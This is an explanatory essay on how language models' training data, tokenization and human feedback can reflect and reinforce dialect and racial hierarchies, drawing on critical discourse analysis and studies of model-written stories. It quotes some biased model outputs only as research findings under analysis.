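# How the language of AI systems reflects and reinforces social power

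## Language, power and how language models learn

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. This ability lets it answer questions, draft letters, summarise documents and judge people's writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. The text these models learn from comes from unequal societies. Some groups publish more than others, some are described in print mostly by outsiders, and some speak in ways that schools mark as mistakes. Linguists, computer scientists and legal scholars therefore study how much the models' output reflects these inequalities and whether it makes them worse.

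### How language carries power

Everyone speaks a *language variety*, a form of a language associated with a place or group, such as Nigerian English or the English of American newsreaders. The *standard language* is the variety that schools, governments and publishers treat as correct. Research on language models most often compares Standard American English (SAE) with African American English (AAE), whose speakers are mainly Black Americans. Many papers call AAE African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

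Language carries power most plainly through judgements of correctness. African American English has consistent rules of grammar, yet Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Language (Technology) is Power* that many people still regard it as "bad" English and its speakers as deficient. Linguists call a shared belief about which ways of speaking are correct, educated or trustworthy a *language ideology*. The most common is the belief that one variety is inherently better than the rest. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, calls this the "myth of the standard language", a term from the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green. People can reject this myth and still accept that a shared written form is useful. The problem arises when they use conventions of spelling and grammar to rank those who do or do not follow them.

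Such rankings also operate between countries. In 2024 the American investor Paul Graham wrote on Twitter that the word "delve" in a stranger's email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Users from Nigeria and elsewhere replied that their schools had taught them such words, and that Nigerians wrote that way before AI existed. Ugwuanyi interprets this as a dispute over who is entitled to judge English.

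Grammar can also reflect and reinforce power. "Police shot a protester", "A protester was shot" and "A protester died during clashes" can all be true of the same event, but only the first identifies who fired. A reporter may have a good reason to use the second, since early on nobody may know who fired. But if reports repeatedly leave out the same kind of actor, readers get a lopsided picture of who does harm. Such choices are a major focus of critical discourse analysis, a method of reading texts closely for wording that supports or challenges relations of power.

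When two witnesses give the same account, a jury may believe only one of them because of how they talk. Blodgett and colleagues describe how people in the judicial system misunderstand or, worse, disbelieve testimony in African American English (AAE), and how AAE speakers are also penalized at school and when looking for housing. In each case, people judge speakers by what they believe about the language variety.

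### How a language model is made

Developers build a model in stages, and their choices at every stage affect whose language the model learns. Most companies keep these choices private. Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document the whole process and release the data.

Developers start by choosing very large amounts of text, which the model learns to predict during *pre-training*. Most of Olmo 3's pre-training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team began with 252.6 billion documents. They removed sites on a blocklist for spam and adult content, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and every page that a language-identification program did not label as English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced the number to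 9.7 billion.

None of those rules mentions dialect, but the next step comes closer to it because it scores the quality of writing. The team trained a classifier, a small program that sorts text, to give each page a quality score. Its examples of good text came from collections of explanations and chat, including ELI5, in which Reddit users explain things in simple terms, and WildChat, which holds real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Its bad examples came from a sample of general web text. "Quality" here means only likeness to the chosen good examples. The team then divided the pages into 24 topics, split each topic into 20 tiers of quality, and set how often each tier would appear. One illustrative curve from Ettinger and colleagues leaves out the lowest-scoring 40% of the data and includes the top 5% seven times.

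They chose the share of each topic by training many tiny models on different mixtures and calculating which mixture would do best on a set of tests. The winning mixture had a far larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does. Different tests would have produced a different mixture of text.

*The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) argues that a language model is a model of whichever variety its training text represents, even if its developers never specified one. It attributes many faults to a mismatch between the variety developers wanted and the one they collected. Ugwuanyi goes further, arguing that ideology enters the data when it is selected and filtered. The Olmo 3 recipe shows where that could happen. Only an audit can establish whether a particular filter discards more AAE than SAE.

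Before training, software called a tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. In one common method, the tokenizer starts with single characters, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text, joins it into one unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers set. Frequent spellings end up as single tokens, while rarer ones stay in pieces. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gives the example of "building", which may be one token, and "buildin'", which may need three. The developers choose the sample, which determines which spellings count as frequent.

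Next comes prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really did follow becomes more probable. In mathematical terms, training lowers the average of

−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it on the basis of everything before it. A probability of 0.5 for the right token costs 0.69; a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The average runs over every position in the training text, so a variety counts in proportion to its number of tokens, and a page that appears seven times counts seven times. Nobody has to write a rule in favour of SAE. If "they are" is far more common in the text than "they be", a model that expects "they are" will have the lower cost. The human choice at this step is easy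 to overlook: developers have let frequency decide what the model learns best.

The result is a *base model*, which does little except continue text. Lambert's (2025) textbook on the next stage of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with stray facts about governors, executive orders and the calendar. An assistant gives only the name, perhaps with the dates in office.

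*Post-training*, which is later training on examples and ratings, turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. It usually begins with questions paired with good answers, from which the model learns the form of a helpful reply. Somebody has to decide what a good answer sounds like. People once wrote most of these answers, but according to Lambert, other language models now produce most of them, so one model's writing style can pass to the next.

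Developers then train the model on people's ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the basic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. First, people rank several possible answers. Second, where more than one person has ranked the same answers, the developers combine the rankings. Third, they use the result to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores any answer. Fourth, they adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers commonly fit the scores so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. A gap of zero predicts an even split, and a gap of one point predicts that about 73% of raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer.

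Developers have to decide whom to recruit as raters, what to tell them, how to check their work and what to do when they disagree. Suppose that seven of ten raters prefer a formal reply and the other three, all from one region, prefer a reply in their own variety of the language. A majority vote drops the three raters' preference from the data, whereas a score of 70% shows that some raters disagreed. Coyne argues that the right method depends on the raters' role, because disagreement is noise if they merely stand in for the developers but part of what the developers need to know if they represent the public.

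The choice of raters matters for language in particular because this kind of training, as Lambert describes it, is largely about style, which is where language varieties differ most visibly. Outsiders know little about who the raters are. Lambert lists their diversity, and how a lack of it affects a model, among the field's open questions. Language models now supply some of the ratings too, but the leading companies do not disclose what share.

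### Bias and harm

Researchers have used the word "bias" for very different faults, and Blodgett and colleagues ask anyone who uses it to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Part of the answer is whether the bias is *overt*, appearing when a text names a group, or *covert*, appearing when the text only implies one, for example through dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) take this distinction from social scientists, who describe a shift in the United States from open racial insult to practices that keep inequality in place without mentioning race.

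Studies define overt tests of bias differently. For Hofmann and colleagues, an overt test names African Americans. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) instead tells the model which dialect a text is in. Because the two kinds of test give the model different information, their results need not agree.

*Allocational harm* occurs when a group misses out on jobs, homes, money or services. *Representational harm* lies in how a text or system describes a group, demeans it or leaves it out. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) divides representational harm into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. It also uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what someone does in speaking and the effect this has on the world, and it locates the harm in the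 effect. A count of stereotypes in a model's output therefore measures a likely cause of harm, and showing the effect on readers requires separate evidence.

*Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) describes how one harm can lead to the other: a system that learns from demeaning language may work less well for the people that language demeans, and so deny them a resource or an opportunity. Blodgett and colleagues accept such links but object to researchers who treat a stereotype as important only because it might affect a hiring decision that nobody has measured. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) states that language systems do not typically hand out opportunities, but that claim quickly became dated, since employers now use language models in hiring.

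### One sentence in two varieties

Hofmann and colleagues give an example in both AAE and SAE. In the AAE version, the writer says "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and explains that such dreams "be feelin too real". The SAE version starts "I am so happy" and ends "they feel too real". The two mean nearly the same, but the AAE version is, if anything, more exact, because "be" here marks something that happens regularly, which SAE leaves to the context or to a word like "usually".

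A researcher puts each version, one in Standard American English (SAE) and one in African American English (AAE), into a prompt such as "A person who says this is", and compares the probabilities the model gives to next words such as "intelligent" and "lazy". Linguists devised this design, called a matched guise experiment, for human listeners, who judge the same content in two varieties. Suppose "intelligent" gets 4% after the SAE version and 2% after the AAE version. The prompt mentions neither race nor dialect and is otherwise identical, so the wording must account for the difference. If the pattern held over many pairs, it would be covert bias. To look for overt bias, the researcher would name the writer's race and see whether the answer changed. A single pair proves little, since a spelling like "feelin" is casual as well as dialectal, and the model might rate all casual writing lower.

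A model's negative assessment of a writer causes representational harm if a reader sees it and comes to think less of the writer. It also causes allocational harm if an employer uses it to sort applications and the writer doesn't get an interview as a result.

The invented result does not show whether the model *reflects* an existing inequality or whether it *reinforces* that inequality by adding to it. To answer the first question, a researcher compares the model with people and with its training text. If human readers judge the two versions just as unequally, the model has reproduced their prejudice. The second question requires a separate comparison, between what happens with the model and what would have happened without it. If six of ten employers would reject a letter that shows traces of AAE, an applicant who writes to all ten still has four chances. If all ten adopt one model that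 rejects such letters, the applicant has none, even though the model only reflects what most employers already did. A model with a far harsher bias adds nothing to the inequality if no one reads or acts on its output.

A model can also reinforce the hierarchy among language varieties through its users. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) argues that when assistants write the standard variety by default and perform worse in others, people have a practical reason to switch to the standard. It also argues that the hierarchy comes to look like a neutral feature of the technology. Researchers can test whether people who write with assistants drift towards the standard more than similar people who write without them, as the argument predicts. Some of what assistant users write will end up on the web, where developers collect it to train later models.

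## What theories of discourse claim about AI-written text

Theories of discourse are meant to explain how ordinary wording can serve powerful groups even when no speaker intends it to. Linguists and sociologists developed most of them before language models existed, by studying newspapers, schools and conversations. They give reasons to expect certain patterns in AI-written text, but only evidence can show whether those patterns exist.

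### Text, practice and society

The best-known framework in critical discourse analysis (CDA) comes from the British linguist Norman Fairclough. *Critical discourse analysis and the marketization of public discourse* (Fairclough, 1993) examines each use of language at three levels: the text itself; how people produce, distribute and interpret it; and the wider society.

Suppose an editor asks an assistant to summarise a police statement and it writes "A protester died during clashes". At the level of the text, the analyst notices that the sentence leaves out who killed the protester. At the level of practice, the analyst asks where the wording came from, who published the summary and how readers understood it. The police may have used the wording, the model may have picked it up from news reports, or raters may have preferred cautious answers. At the level of society, the analyst asks whether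 such wording helps the police avoid blame. Fairclough holds that text and society affect each other through practice, so an analyst who has only the sentence cannot tell whose interests shaped it.

Fairclough argues that society and language shape each other, and warns against studying only one direction of influence. To illustrate how language can bring change, he contrasts the fixed norms for conversation between men and women in the 1950s with the new ways of speaking that came with feminism in the 1970s and 1980s. In his account, dominance is an "unstable equilibrium" that opponents can upset.

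Combining ways of speaking from different parts of life can shape how people understand an event. A 1992 passage reprinted in New Learning Online's *Fairclough on Discourse* gives the example of public talk about AIDS, which mixed the language of venereal disease with that of foreign invasion and pollution. This mixture became a way of understanding the illness. A model that learns from such talk could repeat the mixture to people who never encountered the original.

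In critical discourse analysis (CDA), "critical" refers to links between language and power that the people involved may not see. Fairclough argues that power lasts partly because these links are hard to see. That is plausible, but an analyst who expects power to be hidden can take a lack of visible evidence as a sign of hidden power.

### Who gets to speak, and what speech is worth

In *Discourse, Power and Symbolic Elites*, the Dutch linguist Teun van Dijk (2012) describes symbolic elites as people with privileged access to public discourse, such as politicians, editors, professors and judges. They can often decide who speaks, on what subject and to which audience, while most people take an active part only in conversations with family, friends and colleagues. In *Principles of Critical Discourse Analysis*, van Dijk adds that power and discourse are connected through what people know and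 believe. On this view, controlling a text gives someone influence only if the text affects what its readers think.

Language models concentrate control over discourse in some ways and widen access to it in others. A company that writes an assistant's standing instructions influences the wording of millions of conversations at once, which no newspaper editor could do. But someone with little schooling can now send a landlord a letter that reads like a lawyer's. Van Dijk's theory gives reason to watch both effects but doesn't settle which is larger.

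The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu compared speech to goods on a market, where the value of a way of speaking depends on the audience and on what institutions reward. Schools and governments raise the value of the standard language by requiring it in examinations and official posts. Bourdieu thought this hierarchy was stable because even people who have not mastered the standard language accept it as the proper way to speak. He called power that rests on such acceptance *symbolic power*.

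In one of Bourdieu's examples, the mayor of Pau, in south-western France, gave a speech in 1974 in Béarnais, the local language. A newspaper reported that this greatly moved the audience. Béarnais was many local people's own language, and a farmer who spoke it would have moved nobody. The mayor gained from using it because everyone knew he also spoke excellent French.

If anyone can get polished standard prose from an assistant, such prose should lose some of its social value, but the hierarchy would not necessarily disappear. Employers and teachers may start to value other signals that are harder to obtain, or to suspect polished writing when it comes from people they did not expect it from, as in the dispute over "delve". A senior professor can send an unpolished email with little risk, much as the mayor could speak Béarnais, but a job applicant who does the same risks more.

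### The standard and the listener

The American linguist Rosina Lippi-Green explains how the standard language keeps its prestige. No community speaks in one uniform way, yet schools, courts, broadcasters and employers maintain what she calls the "myth of the standard language". These institutions claim authority over correctness, trivialize other varieties, promise success to people who conform and warn others that they will fail. Lippi-Green observes that communication takes work from both speaker and listener, and that listeners from the dominant group often refuse to do their share when they dislike an accent.

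Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, apply the idea to language models. Like Ugwuanyi, they argue that ideology enters a model through the choice of text, and they add that it also enters through the choice of tests the model must pass. In Hindi, for example, they say "correct" usually means formal written Hindi, at the expense of regional varieties and of Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that millions speak. They also argue that a model that "corrects" African American English (AAE) into Standard American English (SAE) reinforces the belief that AAE is broken. They support this by citing Blodgett and colleagues, who reviewed other papers but did not test what models do to AAE.

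Nelson Flores and Jonathan Rosa, who study language and race in American education, focus on the listener rather than the speaker. They argue that people judged deficient because of their race may still be judged that way after learning the standard language, because listeners hear race in their speech whatever its grammar. The listener need not be white or even a person, since a school's language test can sort pupils in the same way. Flores and Rosa call the beliefs behind such judgements *raciolinguistic ideologies*.

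If Lippi-Green is right, a model should rate the same content lower when its wording departs from the standard. If Flores and Rosa are right, it should also rate the same SAE text lower when cues suggest the writer is Black. A model could show one pattern without the other, so the two accounts call for different experiments.

The theories also lead to different advice. Gillings, Kohn and Mautner (2024), in *The rise of large language models*, describe two attitudes to chatbots that write mostly in the standard variety. Some people expect access to that variety to help speakers of other varieties find work. Others expect it to alienate those speakers from their communities and deprive them of a way to express who they are. Gillings and colleagues think both can be true, as they were before AI. Flores and Rosa's theory casts doubt on the job benefit, since an applicant who uses an assistant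 to standardise a letter may still face discrimination over their name or accent at the interview.

### Text without a human author

Critical discourse analysis normally works with language that people produced for their own purposes, in a context the analyst can investigate. Gillings and colleagues argue that AI-written text fits neither condition well. They imagine a study of how newspapers write about poverty. The researcher knows each paper's politics and owner, which articles are opinion pieces, and who wrote many of the articles, and can use this information to explain a pattern. A model's text about poverty has no such author. They compare the newspaper collection to labelled items in a storage cupboard, and the model's output to what comes out of a food blender.

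They accept that the text has some context. The algorithm, the user's prompts, the later training and the people who wrote the training text all affect the wording, and an analyst should take them into account. Outsiders can rarely see these influences, but how serious this problem is depends on the developer. With Olmo 3, a researcher can at least search the public training data for the phrases the model uses.

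Fairclough's framework applies to AI-written text better than a method based on what the author meant, because its middle level concerns production and distribution, which companies, raters and users all carry out. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to describe what these people contribute. *Positionality* is a term from feminist theory for the social position from which someone speaks or claims to know something. Murray-Rust and colleagues do not regard models as people, but they argue that users treat model output as speech and often give it more credit than it deserves, so it makes sense to ask where it comes from. They trace it to several layers: the training text, the later training, the company's standing instructions, the application and the conversation itself. They also distinguish the builders' social position, the behaviour the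 builders intend and the behaviour that results. A team may intend a model to be neutral about labour disputes and still produce one that describes strikes mainly as disruption.

Gillings and colleagues also argue that models contribute to *homogenisation*, the process by which texts from different writers become more alike. Because models favour common wording, unusual metaphors and turns of phrase rarely appear in their output. Developers can raise a setting called *temperature*, which spreads the probability more evenly over possible words, but common choices still dominate. The groups that already publish most therefore influence the output most. Variety can shrink further when this output is used to train the next model. In the extreme case, called *model collapse*, a model degenerates because it learns from text that models generated. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026)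 calls model collapse a threat to low-resource communities, whose languages have little digital text.

The mechanism is plausible, but its strength depends on how developers train the model and how much fresh human writing they include in its training data. Gillings and colleagues offered a conceptual argument and acknowledged that parts of it were speculative. They had only anecdotal evidence that chatbots mostly write standard English, because no large studies of their output existed yet.

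### What researchers meant by "bias"

Computer scientists were measuring bias in language technology long before chatbots, mostly without using these theories. To find out what they were measuring, Blodgett and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, for papers from before May 2020 with the keywords "bias" or "fairness". They kept those on social bias in systems that process written text, then looked for more by following citations to and from them and checking leading conferences in neighbouring fields. They read each of the resulting 146 papers and classified its stated reasons for studying bias separately from its proposed technique for measuring or reducing it.

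The papers' reasons for their work were often unclear. Sixteen percent gave only a vague reason or none, and 32% showed no apparent moral concern, often treating bias as a matter of system performance. Papers on the same task, such as machine translation, sometimes used "bias" to mean different things. The papers' techniques often did not match their reasons. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a reason, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Fifty papers gave stereotyping as a reason, and 58 proposed a technique for addressing it.

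Blodgett and colleagues made three recommendations:

1. Researchers should draw on work outside their field about language and social hierarchy, and treat representational harms as harmful in their own right.
2. They should say exactly what harm they mean and make the moral reasoning behind it explicit.
3. They should study how people in affected communities use language and live with these systems, and question the power that technologists hold over those communities. This includes asking whether a system should exist at all.

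Blodgett and colleagues illustrate the advice with African American English (AAE). Earlier studies had found that software for detecting offensive posts rated tweets with features of AAE as more offensive. A researcher interested only in performance would treat this as an error rate to reduce, but Blodgett and colleagues also consider how it affects speakers. Platforms may remove more of these tweets, which leaves AAE speakers less room to write freely, and some may change how they write to avoid removal. The paper also retells a story from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about an Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for different kinds of English. When the employee asked about African American English, the boss replied that "Apple products are for the premium market". Bourdieu would have recognised the circle in which discrimination keeps many AAE speakers poorer and a company then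 treats their spending power as a reason to ignore their speech.

The survey describes the field before chatbots. Fifty-four of the papers dealt with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and only 17 with language modelling or dialogue. But the vagueness has continued in later work, according to a review by Ghosh and Wilson that Murray-Rust and colleagues cite. It found that 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI and language models gave no working definition of bias.

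Murray-Rust and colleagues think the word "bias" is part of the problem. Bias is a deviation from a standard. The law can supply that standard in hiring, but nothing supplies one for an essay or a story, so calling such a text biased leaves open what an unbiased version would be. The alternative they propose is suited to describing these texts, but it is less useful to someone a model has rejected for a job, who needs a comparison with other applicants. They accept that bias is a good frame for decisions of that kind.

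### The Stochastic Parrots argument

The most influential attempt to connect training text with social power is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper about the risks of ever larger models. In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that web text, even in huge amounts, is not a fair sample of humanity. They follow the text through several stages and expect dominant views to become more prominent at each one.

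Fewer people from poorer countries are online, and some internet users write far more than others. OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where a 2016 survey had found that 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. In surveys of Wikipedia's editors, women and girls made up between 8.8% and 15%. Harassment also drives some people off the large sites. They write instead in places such as blogs by older people about age discrimination, which have fewer links leading to them, so a web crawler is less likely to find them. Filters then remove more of the text that was collected. One widely used collection left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. The list included "twink", a word gay men use about themselves, so the filter that removed pornography also removed pages that LGBTQ people had written for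 each other.

Bender and colleagues conclude that dominant views, including racist and misogynistic ones, are more common in the training text than in the population. The way this text is selected makes that likely, but their figures on Reddit and Wikipedia count people rather than views. A site whose users are mostly young men could contain more feminist writing than a local newspaper, or much less, so testing the conclusion requires an audit of the text itself.

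Bender and colleagues also describe how a model could fix these views in place, which they call *value-lock*. Social movements deliberately change language. As Black Lives Matter grew, Wikipedia's editors wrote more articles about police shootings of Black people, wrote them faster and revised articles about earlier cases. A model trained before such a change keeps the older account, and they doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to keep up. This concern is weaker now that developers release new models several times a year and many assistants search the web before they answer. A subtler form of the problem remains, because a new way of describing an event starts out as a tiny share of the text, so even a recently trained model may use the older wording more often because there is more of it.

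The "parrot" in the title is a language model, which, according to Bender and colleagues, joins sequences of words based on probability, without reference to meaning and without any intention to communicate. Readers supply the meaning out of habit and assume that someone intended it. When the text demeans a group, no speaker has to answer for it, and it may become training data for the next model.

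In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2021) agreed with most of the Stochastic Parrots paper but raised two objections. The first was that size is the wrong target, since a small model trained on the same text would have the same faults. This seems right, but it does not affect the paper's argument about the text. The second was that the paper takes a political position without acknowledging it. It assumes that a model should reflect the world as it ought to be, while Goldberg considered it at least as legitimate to model language as people use it. A model trained on text without slurs could not recognise one in a threatening message, and a historian who studies old prejudices needs a model that has learned them. Goldberg would often prefer to restrict unacceptable outputs in the application that uses the model.

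In the comments on Goldberg's post, one reader agreed that a model should reflect real usage but doubted that web text does, which was Bender and colleagues' original complaint. Another wrote that the paper never recommended removing slurs from a model's knowledge. Goldberg allowed that the disputed passage could be read as a list of risks for users to weigh, and said that most of the disagreement disappears on this reading. The remaining choice is about how a model will be used, since a faithful record of prejudiced language may suit a historian but be a bad basis for an assistant that helps employers write references.

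Other replies concern meaning. The literary scholar Ted Underwood, in *Mapping the Latent Spaces of Culture*, points out that historians find meaning in nursery rhymes, genres and political trends, though none of these has a single author with a purpose. Underwood regards language models as models of culture. He shares the concern about bias and suggests training separate models on different publications or periods so that researchers can compare their perspectives. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) objects that critics judge models by the critics' own theories of language. It adopts the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak's definition of language as the totality of texts, with frequency as its organising principle. If that is correct, a model's tendency towards common wording is a feature of language itself, but that would not mean that whoever writes most deserves the most influence.

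In *From LLM to LDM*, Lakel (2025) grants for the sake of argument that models do not understand as humans do, but argues that this settles very little, because people act on the text models produce and sometimes mistake it for a person's. Lakel asks instead whose positions the models reproduce, whose they suppress, and how anyone could check. The argument about power does not depend on the claim that models merely parrot text. A system that understood every word could still favour the groups that dominate its training text, and might do so more persuasively.

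### Objections to critical discourse analysis

CDA has had critics since the 1990s, and most of their objections also apply to analyses of AI-written text. The applied linguist Henry Widdowson argued that CDA analysts choose texts and features that confirm what they already believe, then present one possible reading as the meaning. Michael Stubbs, who studies language through large collections of text, objected that analysts relied on short extracts and didn't compare them with other texts. An analyst who claims that a newspaper hides responsibility by not saying who did something should know how often other writing leaves this out. Stubbs also found the reasoning circular, because analysts inferred readers' beliefs from the texts and then used those beliefs to explain the texts.

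The sociologist Emanuel Schegloff objected that an analysis can reflect the analyst's concerns rather than the speakers'. He discussed a telephone call between separated parents about their son's journey home. An analyst looking for male dominance may find it in the father's interruptions, but Schegloff thought the analyst should first establish what the two speakers were doing and what mattered to them.

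Fairclough replied to Widdowson that CDA leaves room for other readings and that its researchers declare their politics, whereas those who use other approaches leave their commitments unstated. In *Critical Discourse Analysis*, van Dijk (2015) is just as open in describing the field as research that sides against inequality. This openness answers a charge of concealment but not Widdowson's main point, since a researcher can declare a bias and still pick convenient examples. The psychologist Margaret Wetherell gave Schegloff a better answer. She accepted that the speakers' own concerns matter, but argued that a researcher may also ask why their society made those concerns available to them.

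The most useful response has been to combine close reading with counts over large collections of text. Gillings and colleagues describe the growth of this approach, called corpus-assisted discourse studies. Fairclough had also presented critical discourse analysis as one method to use alongside others.

AI-written text makes some of these problems easier to address. A researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times, then change one word and ask again, so they have no good reason to rely on a single striking answer. They can still choose prompts selectively, because anyone who tries enough of them will find an offensive reply. Stubbs's point about readers also still applies, since collecting more outputs doesn't show how people interpret them. On Schegloff's point, a model's answer doesn't show what its author cared about, but the user's next message can show how the user understood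 it.

### Five testable claims

The theories lead to five claims that evidence could support or count against.

1. Training material favours some speakers. This follows from Bender and colleagues' account of the web and from van Dijk's theory of access. To test it, researchers can compare the text developers keep with the text they discard, and with how many people use each variety. It would fail if developers kept SAE and AAE at similar rates and the final shares matched the speakers' numbers.

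2. Generated text ranks groups. CDA predicts that models will describe dominant groups more favourably, or more often as people who act and decide. A fair test needs many outputs, chosen by a rule set in advance, and a comparison in which only the group changes. Similar descriptions across groups would count against the claim.

3. Models treat people unequally for how they speak. A matched guise experiment can test Lippi-Green's account, and identical wording under different names can test Flores and Rosa's. If the model gave equal ratings throughout, neither account would hold for it.

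4. Powerful institutions can shape a model's wording. Van Dijk's theory suggests that a government or company with control over much of the available text, or over the model itself, can influence its answers. Similar wording is weak evidence, because both may have drawn on a common source. An experiment that adds the institution's text to the training material and finds no change in the answers would count against the claim.

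5. Exposure changes how people write and think. Fairclough's view that language shapes society depends on this, and so does most of the worry about homogenisation. Researchers can assign people at random to write with or without an assistant, then compare their texts and opinions, preferably again some weeks later. If the two groups do not differ, or the difference disappears once the assistant is gone, the theories have overestimated how much a model's wording affects the people who use it.

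## Close readings and counts of what models write

To test whether language models rank social groups in what they write, some researchers closely read a small number of AI-written texts. Others have models write thousands of short texts and count who appears in them and in what role. Both kinds of study have mostly used stories, because a short prompt leaves the model to fill in what the characters are like.

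### Reading a passage line by line

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a short story about a town that recovers after its mill closes, and receives this invented reply:

> When the mill closed, hundreds of jobs were lost and tensions rose in the town's immigrant community. Mayor Helen Carter listened, and soon she launched a retraining programme. Rosa, a grateful mother of three, was finally given the chance to build a better life. Her journey is a testament to the power of resilience.

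A discourse analyst often starts with the verbs and asks who does what to whom. In this story, Helen Carter listens and launches a programme. Rosa does nothing herself, though somebody gives her a chance, and her better life is still only a possibility when the story ends.

The analyst then looks for actions with no stated actor. "Jobs were lost" is a passive that leaves out whoever dismissed the workers. "The mill closed" is grammatically active but also leaves out whoever decided to close it. Together the two clauses make the dismissals seem like something nobody decided.

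A writer can also mention an event without identifying anyone involved by turning a verb or an adjective into a noun, which linguists call *nominalisation*. "Tensions" could mean that immigrants argued with the mayor or that their neighbours threatened them. "Retraining" doesn't specify who taught whom to do what, and "resilience" replaces an account of what Rosa went through and what she did about it.

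A sentence also takes some things for granted, and these presuppositions remain when someone denies the sentence. "Tensions did not rise in the town's immigrant community" still implies that the town has such a community and that it is a single group. "Finally" implies that Rosa had been waiting. The text attaches her gratitude to her name as a description, so the reader accepts it without learning what she is grateful for.

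The last step is to identify who is missing. The text never mentions the mill's owner or the other workers. It gives the mayor's title and surname, but identifies Rosa by her first name and her three children, without an occupation. An analyst can show that other wording was possible by writing a shorter, more informative version: "The owners closed the mill and dismissed 400 people. Rosa Delgado, a machinist, organised the others, and the mayor agreed to pay for their training."

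One passage cannot show that a model is biased, because the same model might make Rosa the mayor next time. The analyst has also assumed that Rosa is an immigrant, though nothing in the passage identifies her as one. A reader who connects her name with Latin America will see a story about ethnicity, but another may see only a story about unemployment.

### What close readings have found

An early critical discourse analysis of a language model, published in 2023, examined GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It analyzed one completion for each of 56 unfinished prompts about race and gender. Given the prompt "Some people are more intelligent than others. For example, white people are", GPT-3 wrote that people usually consider white people more intelligent than Black people, and gave "a more developed cognitive system" as the reason. When the prompt named women, it wrote that intelligence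 was highly subjective.

GPT-3 offered false evidence of superior intellect only when it ranked white people, white men or men in general first. When it ranked another group first, it gave no reason or withdrew the claim in the next sentence. A count of favourable words could easily have missed this difference. But the prompts practically required a ranking, and a single completion cannot show how often GPT-3 would have given the same answer. Developers now train assistants to avoid such open claims, so later studies have looked for subtler patterns.

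Flattering descriptions can also be limiting. For *Dismantling the Discursive Representation of Women in AI-Generated Life-Changing Narratives*, Sudajit-apa (2025) had ChatGPT write 40 women's magazine articles, using prompts modelled on real articles in *Cosmopolitan*, *Glamour* and two other titles. Sudajit-apa used software to list the most frequent nouns, verbs and adjectives, then read them in context. The most common noun was "journey". Women in the articles "create" and "empower", but they create "a tapestry of resilience", so readers rarely learn what anyone did. The articles also divide women into strong ones who help and weak ones who need help, and they never show men helping.

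Some of this came from the prompts. One requested an interview with the actress Angela Bassett, "who has been through life struggles", which made a story about a journey hard to avoid. Sudajit-apa also treats the frequency of "be" and "have" as a sign that the women do not act, although these are among the most common verbs in English. The study did not count the words in the magazines' own articles, which would have been a natural comparison.

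In *Yet another algorithmic bias*, Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues (2025) started from a school exercise. They had ChatGPT write a story about a bank robbery, then asked it what the characters might look like. It described three men with dark or tanned skin and a light-skinned woman whose appearance would "contrast with criminal activity". Nobody had mentioned race, and a researcher counting pronouns or job titles would have missed the remark.

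For the main study, the researchers collected 82 stories from seven versions of ChatGPT, Meta's Llama 3 and the Brazilian model Sabiá. The prompt, in Portuguese or English, asked for a short story about a Black woman or a white woman. The researchers read all the stories for a general impression and extracted passages with a clear theme. They compared the passages across models and languages, chose the ones that best represented the recurring meanings, and interpreted them in light of history.

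Models' stories about Black women kept returning to ancestry, resilience and the duty to inspire others. One character, Ana, has inherited her strength from ancestors who faced slavery. White women were more often free to start again, like Emily, who leaves her office job, studies art and begins to feel like "a complete person". Bonil and colleagues accept that both plots match the lives of real women, and object only to how regularly models give one plot to each group.

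One of their examples shows how much a close reading depends on the reader. In the model's story, white attackers surround Ana, "believing that their racial superiority gave them the right" to be violent. Bonil and colleagues argue that this wording takes racial superiority for granted, and that the model should have added a word such as "supposedly". But the phrase reports what the attackers believe, and the story describes them as arrogant and prejudiced, so another reader could reasonably take the superiority to be their delusion.

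The researchers also asked the models to find and remove bias in their own stories. One model flagged the phrase "Atlantic breeze" because it might exclude readers who did not know that coast. The rewritten stories mostly paraphrased the originals and kept the same themes.

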